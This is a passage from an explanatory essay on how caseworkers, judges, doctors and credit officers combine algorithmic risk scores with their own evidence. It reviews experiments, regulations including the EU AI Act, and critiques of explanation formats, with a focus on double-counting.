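The evaluative screen had a significantly lower squared error than either alternative (*p* = 0.016 compared with the recommendation), and the differences in time were negligible. But Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favors any design that makes people less likely to follow the model. If people kept the same habits with a model that was right more than about 76 percent of the time, those who saw the recommendation would make fewer of the two mistakes in the table than those who saw the evaluative screen. The true break-even point is probably lower, because people who reject a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

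In a second experiment, 95 other participants also explained their choices. Those with the evaluative screen mentioned the model's evidence more often, while the others relied more on the features themselves. Some noticed that two price ranges had about equally strong support. However, trusting the evidence could lead to errors. For one house, the evidence strongly favored "medium", and every participant who saw the evaluative screen chose it, but the correct answer was "high".

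One participant who saw the recommendation may have double-counted the house's age. This person rejected the model's answer because the house was very old, "which is overlooked by the model", but age was one of the six features, and the screen showed its weight of evidence. The correction could have been fair, since the model may have given age too little weight, but even with the list, this person clearly still didn't believe that the model had taken age into account.

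Hiding the recommendation doesn't prevent double-counting either. A participant could still lower an estimate because a house was old and then lower it again because of the weight shown for age. The software also used naive Bayes, which treats features as independent, although newer houses probably tend to have better kitchens. It therefore counted some of the same evidence twice, as would anyone who added up its weights. The contributions in a logistic regression are less prone to this because the method fits all the coefficients together.

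Such a screen would show a caseworker the three referrals on their own line, with +1.1, and she could add a line for the neighbor's call. That might make it easier for her to notice if she counted the referrals twice, but she would have to do the sum herself, and her total without the call would just be the hidden score. Le and colleagues' participants had no private information beyond general knowledge, so the experiment couldn't test this. Le and colleagues also point out that experts may use the evidence differently from the laypeople they tested.

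### Recommendations designed for the user's response

An agency can also accept that workers will combine advice badly with their own judgment, and choose its advice with that in mind. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) argue that the most accurate recommendation often doesn't lead to the best decisions, because its effect depends on whom it influences.

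Suppose 100 families have identical records, so the model can't distinguish between them. Sixty face clear allegations, and 50 of these need an investigation. The other 40 face vague allegations, and only eight need one. "Investigate" is the more accurate recommendation, since it is right for 58 families. But workers investigate all the clear allegations anyway and follow the recommendation only for the vague ones. "Investigate" therefore leads to 32 unnecessary investigations, while "dismiss" misses eight families that need one. If both mistakes are equally serious, "dismiss" is better, even though it is wrong for most of the 100 families. If missing a family is more than four times as serious as an unnecessary investigation, as the agency may well think, "investigate" is better.

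McLaughlin and Spiess describe each user's response by what the person would decide without a recommendation and whether the person follows or ignores one. They assume that a recommendation never pushes anyone toward the opposite decision. The software can also withhold a recommendation, which may work better in some cases for the same reason that withholding a weak model can help people who neglect overlap. Allegheny County's screening tool already makes recommendations only in some cases, but its defaults depend on the score and the children's ages, not on how screeners respond.

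In an online experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess asked people to make hiring decisions about 25 fictional applicants. An applicant's quality depended on the combination of personality type and role. Participants knew only the role, and the algorithm had data only on personality type. Different participants received recommendations based on different assumptions about how people respond.

Participants made the best decisions with an algorithm designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were uncertain. They outperformed people working alone, the algorithm working alone, and people who received the algorithm's most accurate recommendations. By comparison, people with an algorithm's help outperformed both people alone and the algorithm alone in only 16 of the 53 articles in a review that McLaughlin and Spiess cite.

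The experiment provides little evidence about double-counting, however, because the participants and the algorithm had no information in common. It also used simple fictional cases and did not test professional hiring managers.

The main drawback of this design is the data it needs. An agency would have to know what workers decide without the tool, what happens afterwards and when workers follow a recommendation. Many agencies have only past decisions made without a tool. For these agencies, McLaughlin and Spiess derive a cautious rule that assumes people are more likely to follow a recommendation in cases where they decide badly alone. The software then learns mainly from people's past mistakes. The assumption may be wrong for workers who are confidently mistaken, like the Douglas County teams that explained away scores they disagreed with.

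People's responses can also change with the algorithm. Workers who notice a tool recommending "dismiss" for families with alarming allegations may also stop following it when the allegations are vague. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for this in their general model. Data on how workers responded to one tool may therefore not predict how they will respond to the next.

In principle, an agency could use the same approach to cancel double-counting. If it knew that workers always added 1.1 for the invented family's referrals, it could subtract 1.1 from the score and show 27 percent instead of 53. A worker who double-counted would add the 1.1 back, add 0.9 for the call and reach the correct 73 percent. But a worker who combined the evidence correctly would add only the 0.9 and reach 48 percent. The agency would also be showing everyone a risk it knew was too low, and workers who found out would have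 good reason to stop trusting the score.

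## Demands for explanations with every score, and the objections

A caseworker wants an explanation of a risk score to help her judge a case, a family may want one to contest her decision, and a regulator may want one to check that the agency's tool is lawful. Only the caseworker combines the score with other evidence, so double-counting is relevant only to her purpose. However, much of the law on explanations is written for the family.

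### Reasons for refusing credit

For decades, US lenders have had to give reasons when they refuse credit. As Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) explain in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, the reasons must be specific, such as "length of employment" or "bankruptcy", and in practice lenders give no more than four. The legislative history suggests that Congress mainly wanted to teach consumers where their credit fell short.

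Official guidance suggests two ways to find the reasons for a refusal. The lender can compare each of the applicant's factors with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The same refusal can therefore come with different lists of reasons, depending on which average the lender uses. The lender also doesn't have to explain in the notice how a factor counted. It can list "length of residence" without saying that the applicant had moved too recently.

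A list of the factors that hurt the applicant's score would nearly satisfy these rules, but the lender has to give the actual reasons for the refusal, which can differ from the reasons for the score. For example, if a loan officer sees a passable score but refuses the loan after counting again two old late payments that the score already includes, a factor list could fully explain the score without explaining the refusal. In 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, told lenders that the reasons for algorithmic refusals must be specific and accurate. PYMNTS reported that the regulator also warned that ticking a box on its sample forms may not be enough.

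The notice doesn't prevent double-counting, because it goes to the applicant after the officer has decided. Even if the officer saw it earlier, it would list only facts that counted against the applicant, so the officer could still count a long, clean payment record twice.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

The *EU AI Act* creates a similar right for a wider range of decisions. Article 86 applies when an organization bases a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on the output of certain "high-risk" systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. People who think such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide, notes that this right applies even when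 a person makes the final decision, unlike the EU's older rules, which cover only fully automated decisions.

A factor list would not be enough here. Suppose the neighbor's call raises the caseworker's estimate for the invented family from 53 to 73 percent, and she opens an investigation. The call is a main element of her decision, but it isn't on the list because it isn't in the score. An input list would help explain the system's role, but it wouldn't include the call either.

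Other parts of the Act concern the person who uses the score. As passed in 2024, Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can interpret its output correctly. A caseworker who adds the three referrals to a score that already includes them has arguably misinterpreted it, so these articles come closest to legally requiring protection against double-counting. They don't prescribe a format, so either a clear list of inputs in the instructions or a factor list on the screen might be enough.

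These duties to users do not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scores. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management. Companies therefore have no official standard for how much transparency is enough.

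The amendment didn't change the start date of the right to an explanation in *Article 86*, which is still 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use the right before then.

Under the amended Act, national authorities that enforce fundamental-rights law can obtain a system's documentation through the body that supervises the market. A list of a tool's inputs would show these authorities whether it uses race directly, but not whether other features stand in for race. To find that out, they would need results from many cases, which a factor list for one family can't provide.

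### What decision-makers need and want

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups, demands in *Requirement 4* that criminal-justice risk tools show users how they arrive at their predictions. Users should understand how each variable contributes and how sensitive the prediction is to it. The aim is consistency, so that a defendant's treatment doesn't depend on how a particular judge interprets the score.

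A factor list would only partly meet this demand, because it shows what contributed to the score in one case but not how the score would respond to a change. A table of points like the one for CHADS2 would show both. Using a score consistently also doesn't guarantee using it correctly, since every judge in a courthouse could double-count criminal history in the same way.

The Partnership also asks for clear scales. On one federal pretrial tool with five risk levels, only 35 percent of defendants at the top level missed court or were arrested again before trial, but a judge might assume that the top level means a risk of 80 to 100 percent. A judge who starts from that mistaken estimate will get the wrong answer even if she adds only new information.

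In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 child-protection call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County about possible changes to their screening tool. One proposed screen showed which factors had influenced the score, next to factors that a worker might consider but the tool could not. Six of the eight people who discussed it found it helpful.

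This design fits the problem of double-counting better than an ordinary factor list. For the invented family, "three earlier referrals" would appear on one side and "today's call" on the other, so a worker would see what the score already includes and what she should add. The interviews didn't test whether workers would act on this distinction.

Besides the names of factors, workers wanted to know how much each one counted and to see the records behind it. One screener, shown the factor "the mother's fourth referral", objected that all four referrals might concern the same incident, or come from neighbors reporting each other in retaliation. Either would be a good reason to depart from the score. The screener could use a factor list to decide which record to check, but would need the record itself to settle the question. Another worker wanted "just knowing what data sources it's using", which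 a list of inputs would satisfy.

All eight workers who discussed it liked the idea of removing facts from the calculation to see how the score changed. A tool that did this could prevent some double-counting. Suppose the caseworker knows that one of the invented family's three referrals was a false report, and thinks the referrals deserve a contribution of 0.6 instead of 1.1. Removing them lowers the score from 53 to 27 percent. She then adds 0.6 for the referrals and 0.9 for the call and gets 62 percent, with the referrals counted only once.

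Correlated features make this less reliable. If the model also uses the number of past investigations, the 27 percent still reflects some of the same history, and she would count that part twice. Workers also worried that they might remove facts for biased reasons. They suggested showing supervisors both the original and the adjusted score.

### How judges read hypothetical changes

Some proposals would explain scores with counterfactuals, like those in the house-price experiment. For example, a worker might learn that a family's score would fall below the cutoff with one fewer referral. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, tested such explanations with eight sitting judges from two US states.

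The judges already used the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates scores from nine facts about a defendant, such as age, pending charges and past failures to appear in court. In the study, they read invented cases based on real ones and thought aloud. For each defendant, they saw the nine facts, the scores and a recommendation, which could be anything from release without conditions to detention. After deciding, they saw single changes to the defendant's record that would have altered the recommendation, and could then revise their decision.

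At first, the judges took the hypothetical changes for real ones. One judge, reading about a defendant with two missed court dates, thought the number had dropped to one. Others were puzzled that the same screen showed changes pointing toward both stricter and looser conditions. Once they understood that nothing about the defendant had changed, they generally ignored the explanations. The researchers gave the last four judges a live presentation on how to use the information. Nearly all of them could explain it correctly, but they responded the same way.

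Yacoby and colleagues think the judges' legal training explains this. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted differently. The explanations instead described how the model's output would change if the defendant were different, and the judges saw their job as deciding about the defendant in front of them.

A misread counterfactual could do more harm than double-counting, because a judge who mistakes a hypothetical conviction for a real one punishes the defendant for something that never happened. Double-counting at least involves a real conviction.

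Several judges said they relied on the individual risk factors more than on the scores. One said they tended to accept very low and very high scores, but went back to the individual factors when the score was in the middle. The tool already uses those factors, so if a judge starts from a middling score and then becomes stricter because of missed court dates, those dates count twice. But a judge who sets the score aside and decides from the factors alone doesn't double-count anything. With eight judges and no risk estimates, the study can't show which happened.

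One judge described a sensible use for counterfactuals. If one showed that the recommendation depended heavily on an old missed court date, the judge might ask the lawyers whether the defendant's life had changed since. The explanation would then lead to new information instead of serving as evidence itself.

### A test with credit applicants

In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested explanations meant to help people contest decisions. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, published the study, but it does not necessarily reflect the FCA's views. The researchers asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for a credit card. Each participant saw five applications, each with a decision and an explanation, and chose whether to accept or challenge each decision. Two decisions were correct and three were wrongful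 refusals.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four formats. The first was a table of all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants, but it didn't show which data the algorithm had used. The second, close to a factor list, showed only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each was and whether it helped or hurt. The third added averages and data sources to this list, and the fourth also gave the decision rule. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the screens. For one correctly refused applicant, the full table had six rows, while the factor list had one row showing four debt-collection accounts.

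The table below gives the share of correct judgments with the full data table, and the difference from that share, in percentage points, for each of the other formats.

| | All available data | Factor list | List with averages and sources | Same list with decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Refusal based on one fact alone | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
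| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| (Confident they could challenge a decision) | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

The factor list helped people notice that the algorithm had recorded a debt-collection account that didn't exist. But it made them worse at noticing what the algorithm had left out, such as one refused applicant's income of £280,000. Participants could see that income in the applicant's profile whichever format they had. The list seems to have drawn their attention away from it, as a list might distract a caseworker from the neighbor's call.

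Belton and colleagues suggest that more information may make an error harder to find, or that details of how the algorithm works may lead people to check whether it followed its own rule instead of whether the rule makes sense. The large drop after adding the decision rule fits the second explanation. A caseworker could make the same mistake by confirming that the family has three referrals and then accepting or raising the score without thinking about what is missing.

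The overall gap of 3 points depends on which cases the researchers chose. The formats made no significant difference for correct decisions, so the gap would be smaller for a system that seldom makes mistakes. The researchers also defined mistakes using their own simplified model of missed payments. Participants accepted or challenged decisions instead of estimating a risk, so the experiment can't show whether anyone counted a fact twice.

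Its most useful finding for designers is that people with a factor list felt more able to challenge decisions but judged them less accurately. Requests from workers, like those in Allegheny County, are therefore a good source of ideas but weak evidence about what will improve decisions.

### Use a model simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, one of the researchers behind *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, opposes attaching explanations to complex models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that such an explanation can't be completely faithful, because one that reproduced everything the model does would make the model unnecessary. The explanation will therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user won't know which. Rudin also disputes that complex models are necessarily more accurate, especially for data made up of meaningful facts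 such as age and past arrests.

One of Rudin's arguments is about combining a score with other information. COMPAS, the commercial tool used by US courts, doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to account for that themselves. Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. If they could read the model, they would see what was missing and how much each included factor counted.

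Partnership on AI, by contrast, argues that interpretability may not require a simpler, less accurate model, because developers can provide a separate explanation of a complex one. Rudin would reply that a separate explanation is not fully faithful to the model, and that the complex model may not be more accurate. Who is right depends on the data, and an agency can find out by building both kinds of model and comparing their accuracy.

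A readable model may not stop people from double-counting. US probation officers know exactly what goes into their risk instrument, yet their reasons for overriding it often concern things it already measures. A readable model does make it easy to provide a good list of inputs, but even a simple type of model is hard to read if, like Larimer County's, it has several hundred features.

### Test the model instead

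Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that doctors shouldn't rely on explanations of individual predictions. A heat map can show which part of an X-ray influenced a model, but not what the model detected there. Doctors have to infer that themselves, and they may assume the model detected whatever they would have looked for, which can make a wrong prediction more convincing.

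Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough testing in different hospitals and groups of patients instead of an explanation with every score. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that the drugs are safe and effective. Ghassemi and colleagues still consider explanations useful for helping developers find faults and for auditing how a model behaves overall.

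Testing a model by itself, however, can't show what happens when someone adds to its score. The radiologists gained no accuracy on average from an AI that did well by itself. A trial would have to test the doctor and the model together, as the child-protection trials did with workers and scores.

A doctor with a new blood test result also needs to know whether the score already includes it, and no test of the model's accuracy provides that information. She could find out from an input list, without relying on the case-level explanations that Ghassemi and colleagues distrust. Their argument is therefore an objection to factor lists but not to input lists.

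### Explanations describe a model, not causes

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, argue that patients and doctors usually want to know what causes a disease, but explanations only describe the patterns a model has learned. They simulated data on 20,000 hospital patients, setting the true causes of kidney disease themselves, then trained a model on the data and used SHAP to explain it. The model predicted well (AUC 0.80), but its explanation was a poor guide to the causes.

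Insulin had the strongest association with kidney disease but didn't cause it. Diabetes caused both the disease and the prescriptions, and the model had no data on diabetes. Stopping the insulin would not have protected anyone's kidneys and would probably have made patients sicker. Older age lowered the predicted risk, although it raised the true risk in the general population. The data covered only people in hospital, and older patients were often there for other reasons. Smoking was a cause but contributed least to the prediction, because it worked through high blood pressure, which the model already included.

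Carriero and colleagues add that simple models have the same limitation. Anyone can read the coefficients of a regression, but they describe associations too.

To avoid double-counting, however, a worker needs to know what the score reflects rather than what causes the outcome, and a description of the model is the right kind of information for that. But if she compares the description with her own causal knowledge, she may adjust a correct score and make it worse. A doctor who knows that smoking damages the kidneys might see that it contributes little to the score and raise the estimate, although the score already reflects most of smoking's effect through blood pressure. Or she might see that age lowers the score, assume this is a mistake and correct for it, although the pattern holds among hospital patients.

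A note such as "this list shows what the score reflects, not what causes the disease" might discourage doctors from adjusting the score themselves, but they still wouldn't learn from it that the blood pressure entry already accounts for smoking. Grouping blood pressure and smoking under one entry would at least suggest the overlap.

### Who chooses the short list

Barocas and colleagues object that any short list rests on choices that its readers can't see. Their main concern is advice to people who have been refused something. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that a higher income would help. The applicant could move to a better-paid job, but the lender also counts length of employment, which would reset, so it might refuse again. Waiting for a raise in the current job would increase both income and length of employment, so a smaller raise might be enough. A list that treats the two as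 separate facts doesn't show how they affect each other.

The lender also has to decide which change is easier. Comparing a $5,000 raise with six more months in a job requires a common scale, and the spread of incomes and job lengths in the data doesn't show how hard either would be for this applicant. Good advice would depend on the rest of the applicant's life, including how the change would affect decisions elsewhere. It would also assume that the model won't change before the applicant reapplies.

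Barocas and colleagues see a paradox in having lenders choose which reasons to give applicants. Explanations are supposed to respect people's autonomy, but a lender who picks the most useful reasons is deciding what is good for the applicant, and can do that well only by collecting more private information. The choice also gives the lender power it could use for its own benefit. Giving applicants more reasons, or letting them try out changes, would reduce that power but might eventually reveal the whole model, which lenders want to keep secret.

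Much of this objection doesn't apply to a caseworker, because she isn't trying to change the family's record and doesn't need to know which facts would be easiest to change. The point about hidden choices does apply, because she may count a factor a second time if the list leaves it out. An agency can partly address this by showing the baseline, the display threshold and the combined effect of the unlisted factors on the screen. It could also let workers open the full list.

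Secrecy is harder to solve. A searchable list of inputs would reveal much less than a list of weights, and a worker could type "arrest" to find out whether the model has arrest records. But a reliable list would have to include only the features the model uses, and in Larimer County the developers have agreed to keep those features confidential.
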